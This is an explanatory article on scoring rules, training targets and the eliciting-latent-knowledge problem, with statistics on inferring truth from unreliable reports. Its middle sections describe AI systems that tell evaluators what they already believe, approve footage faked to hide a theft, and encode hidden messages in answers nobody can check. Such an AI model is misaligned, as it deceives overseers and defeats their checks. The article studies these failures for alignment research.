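# Training AI to predict what people say or to infer what is true

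## Scoring rules, labels and hidden facts

A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, first learns by predicting text. It receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. A formula turns the probability of the actual next word into a penalty, and training adjusts the model to reduce that penalty. Later training often uses human judgements instead of text. A person marks an answer as right or wrong, and the model learns to match the mark.

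Training an AI to predict text or the labels people give has an exact mathematical goal, but the goal is to match what people write or judge, and people are sometimes wrong. AI safety researchers have asked whether a system trained this way will keep reporting what people believe when it has better information. Some propose using human statements instead as noisy evidence about facts that nobody recorded. The mathematics behind the question is older than language models and comes largely from work on scoring weather forecasts.

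### Grading a forecast

A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain is neither plainly right nor plainly wrong when the rain comes, so grading her takes a formula, and a poor formula invites gaming. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that a forecaster often found it easier to analyse the grading system than the weather. His remedy was a squared error. Write q for the forecast probability of an event and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. The Brier loss is (q − y)². A forecast of 0.7 costs 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. (Brier himself added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure.)

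The main alternative is the logarithmic score. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the score back at least to 1952.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she actually holds, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, but here they are losses, as is usual in machine learning, so lower is better.

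Some attractive scoring rules are not strictly proper. One such rule scores a forecaster by the probability she placed on the actual outcome. If she thinks rain is 70 per cent likely and reports q, her expected score is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, so she does best by reporting that rain is certain. Scoring her by the share of correct calls is proper but not strictly proper, because every report above 0.5 gives her the same expected score.

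The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper, and the proof is short. Let p be the probability of the event. The expected Brier loss from reporting q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term vanishes only at q = p. For the logarithmic score the expected loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

whose slope in q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). The slope is negative below p and positive above it, so the minimum again lies at q = p and nowhere else.

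There are infinitely many other strictly proper rules. McCarthy described their general form for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts that by Savage's work of 1971 they had become a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. For each rule, the best attainable expected reward plotted against p is a strictly convex curve. Reporting q when the probability is p earns an expected reward equal to the height, at p, of the line that touches the curve at q. That line lies below the curve everywhere except at q, so any report other than p lowers the expected reward. Every strictly convex curve gives such a rule, and the best report under all of them is p.

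### What training aims at

In training, the system also receives an input x, such as a question or a half-finished sentence, and the procedure scores its forecast against a label y, the recorded answer or text. Training minimises the average loss over many such pairs. Since the system may give a different forecast for each x, the derivation applies to each x separately, and the function with the lowest average loss returns the probability of the label given the input. *TokenPB* (2026), a paper on robot control, proves this for the logarithmic score with any number of possible labels. A system that minimised its loss exactly would compute this function, called the training target, but real networks only approximate it.

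Language models are trained with the logarithmic score. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is the sum of the negative log probabilities that the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, given all the text before it. The expected value of this loss splits into two parts. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), which applies the same method to particle physics, identifies the first part as the entropy of the data, which is unpredictability that no model can remove. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the data's and is zero only when the two match.

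More data brings the system closer to this target. Gneiting and Raftery note that fitting a model by optimising a strictly proper score brings the estimate closer to the true parameter as the sample grows. "True" here refers only to the distribution that produced the labels.

### Seventy wrong answers in a hundred

Suppose a dataset contains 100 recorded answers to the question "Do people use only a tenth of their brains?" The correct answer is no, but 70 of the recorded answers are "yes". The input is the same for every answer. If "yes" is coded as 1, then p = 0.7, and we can compare the average loss of different forecasts.

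| Forecast of "yes" | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 1.64 |
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 3.23 |
| 0 | 0.70 | infinite |

The true answer is 0, but a system that gives it has more than three times the Brier loss of one that answers 0.7, the rate at which people repeat the popular error. Under the logarithmic score, even an answer of 0.01 has about five times the minimum loss. Under both rules, the loss grows as the answer moves from 0.7 towards 0.

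The arithmetic is correct. Brier's example has the same structure: it rained on 3 days out of 10, and the best constant forecast was 0.3. That forecast scored 0.42 in Brier's version of the rule, which doubles the table's 0.21. A rain forecaster should want the forecast to match how often it rains. The rule works equally well in the brain example, but there it measures how often people say yes.

The best forecast would still be 0.7 under any other strictly proper scoring rule, or with a million more answers in the same proportion. Richer inputs would change it. If the records showed who was answering, the system might learn to forecast 0.05 for neurologists and 0.8 for everybody else. Those forecasts would be better, and a careful reader could learn something from them, but each would still be the probability that a certain sort of person says yes.

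### Measurements, judgements and text

How much this matters depends on where the label comes from.

When the label is a measured outcome, such as the reading of a rain gauge, matching it is nearly the same as being right, but instruments err. If it rains on half of all days and the gauge misses one rainy day in ten, the records show rain on 45 per cent of days, and a forecaster who says 0.45 will outscore one who says 0.5. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, makes the general point that, with imperfect observations, proper scoring rules favour good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth. He constructs corrected scores that equal, on average, the scores the forecasts would have received if judged against the truth. Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, show how measurement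 noise can make a perfect forecast look too narrow, and propose another correction.

Ferro's correction requires knowing how the recorded value varies for a given true value. Bessac and Naveau's also requires a probability distribution for the true value itself. Both requirements are reasonable for a wind sensor, since its errors are usually modest and an engineer can test it against a better instrument.

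They are much harder to meet when the label is a human judgement of a fact. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a system that learns to say whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Matching the label gives the true answer only when the engineer is right. If the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, the engineer labels it "correct", and the system scores best by answering "correct" too.

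The effect of the engineer's mistakes depends on whether they can be predicted from the code. Suppose she mislabels one snippet in ten at random. The optimal forecast for sound code is then 0.9 instead of 1, but the more probable label is still the true one. If she always misses the same kind of fault, the optimal forecast reproduces that mistake in full, so the more probable label for code with that fault is false. Friedl and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of mistakes as noisy and learnable.

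The third kind of label is a piece of text. When a model predicts the next words of a web page, the label is whatever the author wrote. A perfect prediction reproduces those words, but they may be false because the author may be lying, joking, writing fiction or mistaken. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the sentence "AI will never surpass humans". Its presence in the training data shows that somebody wrote it, but not whether it is true. Bengio and colleagues also point out that asking a system that imitates text to make only true statements doesn't solve this, because people who receive that request sometimes say false things. The request becomes part of the model's input, and the model still estimates the probability of the text that follows.

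### Facts that nobody recorded

In the brain example, the dataset contains 100 answers but no entry for the fact itself. Statisticians use the term "latent variable" for a quantity that is missing from the data and that we have to infer from it. Here the latent variable is usually whether a claim is true.

Friedl and colleagues add that whether a variable is latent depends on who is observing. Their example is Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers had worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. It was still latent for all of them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846, within one degree of the predicted position. A system and its trainers can differ in the same way, because the system has more data or draws better conclusions from the same data. The trainers can reward an answer only according to what they observe or believe, not according to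 a fact that is latent for them.

The standard way to reason about latent variables is Bayes' rule. It starts from a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis holds. Rescaled so that the results add up to 1, these products are the posterior. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who has to decide whether a player is offside and relies on a linesman who is right 99 per cent of the time. Suppose that in situations like this one the player is offside one time in five. If the linesman signals offside, the posterior probability is

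(0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.96.

The referee observes only a report, not the fact itself, and combines the report with what he knows about the reporter. Doing this with many reporters of unknown reliability is harder and has its own statistical literature.

The referee example also shows the difference between "truthful" and "honest", which people often use interchangeably. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives the value that the speaker or system considers most probable. A referee who trusts a good linesman's report when it is, on a rare occasion, mistaken gives an honest answer that is not truthful. In another version, the linesmen are faultless, but the referee wrongly believes that somebody has bribed them, so he ignores a correct report and disallows a good goal. His answer is also honest but not truthful, though here the error comes from his beliefs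 about the world rather than his evidence.

Work on scoring rules also uses the word "honest" in a way that can mislead. Gneiting and Raftery write that proper scores encourage a forecaster to be honest, which is correct if she wants a good score and expects someone to check the outcome. But if the outcome is what people will answer, the rule encourages her to report her honest opinion about their answers, even if she knows those answers are wrong. Friedl and colleagues add that a scoring rule gives an incentive to a forecaster who already has goals, whereas training shapes the system itself, which then has to answer questions that nobody is scoring.

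### A precise target and a truthful one

The first of two demands is for a precise target. Exactly one function should have the least loss, and it should be possible to work out mathematically which one before anyone runs the training. Bengio and colleagues want this for safety. If exactly one probability is correct for each question, a system at the optimum has no freedom to choose an answer for its effect on the world. They contrast this with an instruction to behave ethically, which they think nobody can spell out formally without listing every case.

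Text prediction with the logarithmic score meets the demand under two conditions. First, the outcome probabilities p must not depend on the forecast q, because the derivation held p fixed while q varied. A published election forecast can move votes, an example Bengio and colleagues raise, and then the simple proof no longer applies. Second, the inputs must occur in training, because the average loss covers only those. On other inputs, any answer is compatible with a perfect score, so a system with a perfect score could still be a human simulator, which answers with whatever its human evaluators would believe.

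The second demand is for a truthful target, meaning an optimum that tracks the facts where people are wrong. In the brain example, this target would be close to 0. Some answers may still be false, since even the best use of the evidence sometimes leads to a wrong call, as it did for the first referee. But the target must be able to differ from the majority view when the evidence goes against it.

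Text prediction fails this demand by construction. Telling human raters to reward only true answers doesn't fix this, because they can only reward what they judge to be true, so the target is again a distribution of labels. Bengio and colleagues propose to aim at the Bayesian posterior instead. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) defines honesty as approximating that posterior, with the truth of a hypothesis as a latent variable and most ordinary sources entered only as records that somebody made a claim. A given prior and likelihood determine a unique posterior, so this target can be precise. Its truthfulness depends on what the prior and likelihood assume about how people come to say things. If they assume that a popular belief is nearly always correct, 70 wrong answers out of 100 will push the posterior towards the popular error, even if it is calculated exactly.

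## Why a trained system may report what its evaluator believes

Trainers can reward only what they observe or believe, so their labels don't determine whether a system with better information will share it or tell them what they already think. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a system to report what it knows, including facts its evaluators cannot check. The name and the standard example come from a report by the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment.

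### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. A camera films the room holding the diamond, and an AI system operates machinery too complicated for the owners to control. The system's main component is a predictor, a network that takes in the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, another model learns to predict their judgements, and the system carries out the actions with the best predicted judgement.

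The search for good footage may turn up actions that fake it. A screen in front of the lens can show a diamond that is no longer there, and the owners will approve. The predictor could hardly forecast this footage correctly unless its internal calculations reflected the tampering. This is what Christiano and colleagues mean when they write that the predictor "knows" about it. They propose adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

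The reporter needs training too, and the owners can label only situations they understand. The obvious plan is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything it does, including its clumsy attempts at tampering. The reporter is trained on people's answers about these easy cases and then has to answer questions about a stronger AI's plans. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible, at first sight, that the reporter would answer these harder questions honestly, since the predictor already represents what is happening and the reporter only has to put it into words.

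To show how the plan could fail, they assume that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by arrows that show which depends on which. The two nets may divide up the world differently. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human's has one for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "out of the country". A direct translator works out the human's variable from the predictor's variables, by finding the points where there is diamond and checking whether they are inside the vault. A human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to compute what a person who saw them would conclude.

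| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a screen that shows the diamond | The diamond | No | Yes |

Training contains cases like those in the top two rows, where people know what happened. The two reporters give the same answers in these cases, so they have the same loss under any scoring rule, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. They disagree about the hidden theft, the case the owners built the reporter for. If training has produced the human simulator, its answers will make any plan that deceives people well enough look acceptable.

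Labeling errors make this problem worse. If people misread some of the training footage in a predictable way, the human simulator reproduces their mistake, while the direct translator is penalized for answering correctly.

### Attempts to break the tie

Christiano and colleagues test remedies with a game. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" describes a conceivable predictor for which that strategy would produce a bad reporter. One such case, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject the strategy, because they want a method that keeps working however capable the predictor becomes.

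One remedy is to get better labels from a trusted person, who could operate the vault herself, try to fool an observer, and then label what really happened. Suppose a hundred software faults would let her disable the camera. If the observer thinks of only three and misses the one she used, a reporter that simulates the observer will give the wrong answer. But training could also produce a reporter that simulates an ideal observer, who checks all hundred. That reporter would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

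Other remedies add a penalty for some feature of the reporter itself. Suppose that training minimises L + λC, where L is the share of training questions on which the reporter's answer differs from the label, C is the reporter's complexity and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If people make predictable mistakes on a share ε of the questions and are otherwise right, the direct translator has L = ε and the human simulator has L = 0. Writing C_T and C_S for their complexities, the translator has the lower total when

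λ(C_S − C_T) > ε.

If the translator is simpler, training favors it when the labels are perfect, and also when errors are rare enough. Christiano and colleagues therefore treat label errors as secondary. They suggest reducing ε by skipping questions on which people are unsure and by rechecking the few labels that influence the reporter unusually strongly. They consider the sign of the left-hand side, which depends on whether the translator is simpler, the harder problem.

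We might expect the translator to be simpler than the human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, whereas the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. But this may not hold for a very large predictor. C_S depends on the human's model and stays the same, while C_T can grow as the predictor's model becomes less like the human's. If the predictor represents the world as physical fields, the translator has to identify atoms from fields, molecules from atoms, and solid objects from molecules before it can count the people in a room. At some size C_T may exceed C_S, and then the penalty selects the human simulator even if every label is correct.

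Penalising computation time looks more promising. To answer a single question, the human simulator has to reason through the human's model, while the translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. However, if the predictor has ten trillion variables, even looking up an answer may take a lot of computation. The saving also matters only if the training questions make the simulator do a lot of work, and the hardest questions may not help because both reporters could fail on them, as with an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues do not regard this counterexample as final, and leave open whether a clever choice of training questions could give the translator a lasting advantage.

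*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising a reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. The human simulator seems to need the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last, after the theft itself. But the penalty can fail if a robber rigs the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has rigged the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though it isn't yet certain that he will steal it. A reporter under pressure to answer early can stop there and say "yes" when asked whether the diamond is safe.

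None of this proves that ELK is impossible. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that even the worst case has a solution.

### A prize for solutions

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited the public to submit better proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. A proposal could win by withstanding the counterexamples already listed, so a prize did not mean that the problem was solved. The organisers later described new counterexamples to the winning proposals.

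Several entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. They reasoned that the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, while a direct translator will distinguish two situations that produce identical footage and differ only in whether the diamond is there.

A reporter can vary its answers without learning anything about the diamond. Suppose a person watching the footage would be 95 per cent sure that the diamond was safe. The reporter could use the predictor's state as a random seed, the number that starts a random number generator, and answer "safe" 95 times in 100 and "stolen" the other five. Its answers would then depend on the predictor's state, as the reward requires, but the reporter would be sampling them from what a person would believe. If simulating a human is much easier than translating, this reporter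 is also easier to compute than a direct translator.

A stronger family of proposals rewards the reporter when its answers help another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers would normally help little. But the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words or, if the trainers restricted the wording, in answers that nobody can check. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of events on the dark side of the moon. Almost any account of them is consistent with the footage from the vault, so the choice of account can carry a message. Trainers could leave out questions about the moon, but whenever tampering is possible, the footage also leaves some relevant facts unsettled.

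Another proposal is to train a series of reporters as the predictor gradually becomes more capable. When the predictor is simple, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer, and each later reporter would need only a small change to stay honest. The organisers relate this to an optimistic view common among machine learning researchers, that a system which starts out honest will stay honest because that takes a smaller update than becoming dishonest. Their counterexample is a predictor that develops a second, very different method of predicting the world. The translator would then need a new part to handle the second method, and adding a human simulator for that method could be easier.

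Some entrants wanted to train on the judgements of better and better evaluators and extrapolate to the truth. A reporter could instead learn to simulate an evaluator slightly better than any in the training data, who would still miss some tampering. Labelling each judgement with its evaluator's quality would stop the reporter from treating all the evaluators as one person, but it would leave open what the reporter does when asked for a quality absent from the data. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) discusses a similar idea for language models, which are trained under oversight of varying quality and then asked in use to meet an "ideal" evaluator's standard. The same objection applies if that ideal lies outside the range of quality in training.

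Many of these counterexamples assume that imitating a person's conclusions is easier than translating the predictor's knowledge. The Alignment Research Center describes situations where this would be true but does not estimate how common they are.

### A formal version

Friedl and colleagues replace the sketches with definitions and proofs. They use causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables with three kinds of node. Chance nodes stand for facts about the environment, decision nodes for what an agent does, and utility nodes for the score the agent is trained to raise. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means the agent has that variable's value when it decides.

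Their main example is an AI weather reporter that answers questions about the weather. Its decision D is the answer, and the arrows into D come from the question Q and from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Another chance node, Y, represents whether the sun was shining. Y has arrows to the measurements, because sunshine affects them, but none to D, because the agent does not observe sunshine directly. There is also no arrow from Y to the utility node U, because the developers have no sunshine measurements either and so cannot make the score depend directly on sunshine. They can give 1 point for a correct temperature and 0 for a wrong one, but they can score an answer about sunshine only against what they infer.

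The diagram also represents changes in the environment. If temperatures average 10°C in training and the reports later come from countries averaging 20°C, only the distribution at the temperature node changes. Friedl and colleagues define an agent by how it responds to every such change, and call it robustly capable if its response always earns the highest expected score. For example, suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", while the developers check answers against a different station. A robustly capable agent that learns of the fault will stop repeating the reading and infer the wind from the other measurements.

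The paper makes the difference between truthful and honest answers exact by using two diagrams, one for the real environment and one for the agent's beliefs about it. Truthfulness depends only on the first. An answer y to a question about Y is honest if, under the second,

Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | what the agent observes)

for every other possible value y′. An agent that gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, rain 0.2 and fog 0.2 is therefore honest if it answers that the sun is shining. The definition concerns the best guess and ignores how confident the agent is, unlike the scoring rules for probability forecasts.

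Theorem 4.1 shows that the two properties coincide if the agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer, meaning that in the real environment they leave exactly one value with probability 1. The proof builds on an earlier result by Richens and Everitt that an agent must have a nearly correct model of its environment if it loses little expected score under any change in that environment. If the agent falls short of the best possible score by at most δ, it gives the true answer a probability of at least 1 − kδ, where k is a constant for that environment. When kδ is below one half, the true answer is the agent's best guess, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.

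This would let developers train for honesty by rewarding true answers. But the requirement that the observations settle the answer is strict. The referee, no matter how capable, does not meet it, because his linesman is right only 99 per cent of the time. Developers also still need to know which answers are true.

### When the evaluator makes mistakes

Friedl and colleagues next add a node E for the evaluator's verdict. The agent scores 1 if its answer matches E and 0 otherwise. They use the term "evaluation simulator" for an agent that answers with the evaluator's best guess. The term generalizes "human simulator", since the evaluator could be a machine.

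In their code example, Y is whether a piece of code is correct and E is a human engineer's verdict. The engineer makes a learnable mistake if, given what the agent observes, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. If the code has a subtle fault of a kind she regularly overlooks, the agent might give a probability of 0.95 that she will pass it and only 0.02 that it is correct. The agent's expected score is then 0.95 for answering "correct" and 0.05 for answering "incorrect".

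Theorem 5.1 generalises this. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, and therefore dishonest. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the agent with the highest score must give the evaluator's answer even where its own model supports a different one. The theorem covers only agents that reach the highest possible score. As the inequality for the two reporters shows, training with a strong enough penalty on complexity could instead produce an agent that does not copy a rare mistake and so scores slightly lower.

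The engineer might label every piece of training code correctly but still be fooled by code that an adversary wrote to hide its faults. By Theorem 5.2, if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares two goals. One gives a point for the answer that is most probably true, and the other gives a point for matching the evaluator. Both reward the same behaviour on the training data, because the evaluator is always right there, but they reward opposite answers on the adversary's code. An agent that pursues the second goal everywhere is therefore optimal in training, and an indifferent strategy provides no basis for rejecting it. Friedl and colleagues treat this as goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays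 capable in new situations but pursues a goal that only happened to agree with the intended one during training.

### What the theorems assume

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same set of variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. This removes the difficulty that most of the ELK report is about, which is that the predictor's concepts may not match ours. The theorems therefore show that the risk of an evaluation simulator remains even when translation is trivial, but not what an honest answer would be if nothing in the agent's model corresponded to the question. Christiano and colleagues similarly consider only plain questions for which some answers are clearly wrong, such as whether a diamond is in a room. Friedl and colleagues also limit themselves to questions about the values of variables, which excludes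 questions about causes.

Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 hold for almost all environments that meet further technical conditions: there is a single decision and a single score, the best policy depends on how the environment behaves, and the agent's answer affects nothing except its score. The last condition fails when people act on the answer in a way that changes what the score depends on, as when a published election forecast moves votes. Friedl and colleagues say their results also cover systems that are not agents, including the Scientist AI, a design by Bengio and colleagues for a system that only estimates probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which develops that design, concedes that ELK is "not fully resolved" but argues that its safety guarantees do not require a full solution.

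Theorem 5.2 depends most heavily on the assumption of indifference. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. If it could produce any agent with a perfect training score, the conclusion follows as long as one of those agents is an evaluation simulator, and most of the proof is devoted to showing that one always is. The paper's abstract goes further and rules out certainty for any feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour. But two strategies can grade behaviour identically and still tend to produce different agents, because learning algorithms find some functions more easily than others. If the developers knew that their algorithm reliably found the honest agent first, the strategy would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply.

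"May produce" means that the developers cannot rule out an evaluation simulator. Training might produce one in every run or in one run out of a million, and only tests on trained models can show which is closer to the truth. The penalties in the ELK report were meant to give developers a reason to expect the honest agent, but for each one, Christiano and colleagues could imagine a predictor that defeated it.

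## Inferring facts from unreliable reports: the statistics

Most proposals in the ELK report start from a reporter trained to match human labels. Statisticians have long treated such labels as evidence about something nobody recorded. The referee in the offside example did this with one linesman whose accuracy he knew. When there are many sources of unknown accuracy, we have to estimate both their accuracy and the facts from the same reports.

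### Two answers from the same reports

Take a claim with a prior probability of 0.5. Three sources assert it. Each source asserts true claims with probability 0.8 and false ones with probability 0.3. The sources are also independent, in the sense that once we know whether the claim is true, one source's report tells us nothing more about another's. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the claim is true is

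(0.5 × 0.8³) / (0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.3³) = 0.512 / 0.539 ≈ 0.95.

A system that learns to predict reports has to answer a different question, which is whether a fourth source of the same kind will assert the claim. The probability of that is

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3 ≈ 0.775,

and this is the forecast with the best expected score under any strictly proper scoring rule. More evidence doesn't bring the two numbers together. If ten sources out of ten assert the claim, it is true with a probability above 0.9999, but the forecast for the eleventh source is still just under 0.8, because these sources assert only four true claims in five.

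Anyone who knows the two rates can convert one answer into the other. If t is the probability that the claim is true, the forecast for the next report is 0.3 + 0.5t, so a forecast of 0.775 means t is 0.95. A system that predicts reports well may therefore already have the information it needs to judge the claim. But the conversion depends on the rates, which are usually unknown.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

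Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied this problem in patient records and showed how to estimate each observer's error rates even when the patient's true response is unavailable. In their model, every item has a hidden true class, and every observer has a table with the probability of giving each label to an item of each class. For a source that either asserts a claim or doesn't, the table reduces to two rates, such as the 0.8 and 0.3 above. The model also assumes that the observers are independent in the sense just described. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, call this assumption debatable but say the model has been very useful in practice. Its main use today is in crowdsourcing, where many non-experts label the same data.

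The estimation method is called expectation-maximisation, or EM. Suppose our three sources report on 10,000 claims, half of them true. On average, all three sources assert 2,695 of the claims, exactly two assert 2,865, exactly one asserts 2,685, and none assert 1,755. A statistician sees only the reports, but to keep the example short, assume she also knows that half the claims are true and that the sources are equally good. She guesses that each source asserts a true claim with probability 0.7 and a false one with probability 0.4.

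In the expectation step, she uses the guessed rates to calculate how likely each claim is to be true. The probability is 0.84 if all three sources assert the claim, 0.60 if two do, 0.30 if one does and 0.11 if none do. In the maximisation step, she weights each claim by its probability, so one at 0.84 counts as 0.84 of a true claim and 0.16 of a false one. She then calculates the rates at which the sources asserted true and false claims, counted this way, and gets 0.74 and 0.36. A second round gives 0.77 and 0.33, and further rounds approach 0.8 and 0.3. Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure" in their abstract.

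EM is not guaranteed to find the best answer. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) note that each round raises the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed reports under the estimated rates, but that EM can stop at a local peak that depends on the starting guess. In our example, a statistician who starts with equal rates for true and false claims gives every claim a probability of 0.5 and gets 0.55 for both rates, and further rounds don't change these estimates. Zhang and colleagues avoid bad starts by dividing the workers into three groups and making a rough first estimate from the pattern of labels across the groups. They prove that, under certain conditions, one round of EM from this start gives close to the best accuracy any method could guarantee.

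### Why three sources are better than two

Even a perfect algorithm can't choose between two sets of rates that fit the reports equally well. Hidden quantities are called identifiable if only one setting of them fits the distribution of the observed data. If they aren't identifiable, even unlimited reports of the same kind wouldn't determine them.

Reports from only two sources are not enough to determine how reliable the sources are. Suppose each source asserts 55 per cent of claims, and both assert the same claim 36.5 per cent of the time. We would expect these figures if half of all claims were true and each source asserted true claims at a rate of 0.8 and false ones at a rate of 0.3. We would also expect them if 80 per cent of claims were true and the rates were 0.675 and 0.05. When both sources assert a claim, its probability of being true is 0.88 in the first case and 0.999 in the second.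 A third source with the same rates would help distinguish the two cases, because all three sources would assert 27 per cent of claims in the first case but under 25 per cent in the second.

*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) uses Joseph Kruskal's theorem about three-way tables to give general conditions for identifiability. For claims that are either true or false, there must be three independent sources, and each must assert true claims at a different rate from false ones. If the hidden variable has r possible values and each report is still a yes or a no, then 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 sources are enough for almost all settings of the rates, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This gives three sources for two values and five for four. The theorem assumes that we know the number of possible values.

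Counting unknowns is a poor substitute for these conditions. Allman and colleagues cite a model with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no reports, in which infinitely many settings of the unknowns fit the same data, even though there are only 14 unknowns and the reports provide 15 independent numbers. This happens because the set of distributions the model can produce has only 13 dimensions.

Ibrahim and colleagues prove that the rates can be recovered just by comparing several annotators in pairs, provided that for each class at least one annotator hardly ever gives that label to an item outside the class. The method doesn't require knowing who these annotators are. It also needs less data, because pairs of labels are more common than triples.

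### Swapping true and false

All of these results come with the qualification "up to label swapping". In our example, exchange the two rates, so that each source asserts true claims with probability 0.3 and false ones with probability 0.8. The three assertions now make the claim true with probability 0.027/0.539, or 0.05. A fourth source will assert it with probability

0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.8 ≈ 0.775,

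exactly as before. Every other prediction about the reports also stays the same, including how often two or three sources agree. The covariance between two sources' reports, which measures how far they agree beyond chance, shows why. If π is the share of claims that are true and the rates are a and b, the covariance is π(1 − π)(a − b)². Squaring removes the sign of a − b, so the reports reveal how strongly the sources respond to the hidden variable but not in which direction.

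A perfect score for predicting reports therefore gives no reason to prefer 0.95 to 0.05, however many reports there are. A system could represent the hidden variable perfectly without establishing which of its two values means "true".

Bayesian methods don't avoid this, and Allman and colleagues warn that label swapping can cause them major problems. Suppose we give each reading a prior probability of 0.5. After millions of reports, the readings are still equally probable, and the posterior probability of a claim that all three sources assert is the average of 0.95 and 0.05, which is 0.5. If we instead give the first reading a prior probability of 0.9, the posterior is 0.86. Both posteriors are precise, but the reports don't affect the relative weight of the two readings.

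In practice, researchers rule out the swap by assumption. Zhang and colleagues require that, within each of their three groups, the average probability of the correct label is higher than that of any particular wrong one. Other papers, according to *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016), require the workers' average accuracy to exceed one half by some margin. Our sources are right about 80 per cent of true claims and 70 per cent of false ones, so their average accuracy is 0.75 on the first reading and 0.25 on the second, which the requirement rules out. The requirement still allows some sources to be bad. A single source that gets things backwards can be detected because it disagrees with the others, but a reversal across all the sources can't be detected from the reports.

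We can also tell the two readings apart if we know what share of claims is true. The swap changes this share from π to 1 − π, so if we know that 30 per cent of claims are true, we can reject a reading in which 70 per cent are true. This doesn't help in our example, where the share is one half.

We can reasonably assume that people are right more often than not about everyday matters. Most people who say it is raining, for example, have looked outside. But this assumption is least reliable on the topics where we would most want a system to correct us.

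### Checking some of the claims

A better way to rule out the swap is to find out whether some of the claims are true. Suppose an investigator establishes that a claim is true, and the records show that all three sources asserted it. All three sources assert a true claim with probability 0.512 under the first reading and 0.027 under the second, so this check favours the first reading by 19 to 1. A second check with the same result raises the odds to about 360 to 1, so verifying a few claims could be enough to decide how to interpret the reports on millions of others.

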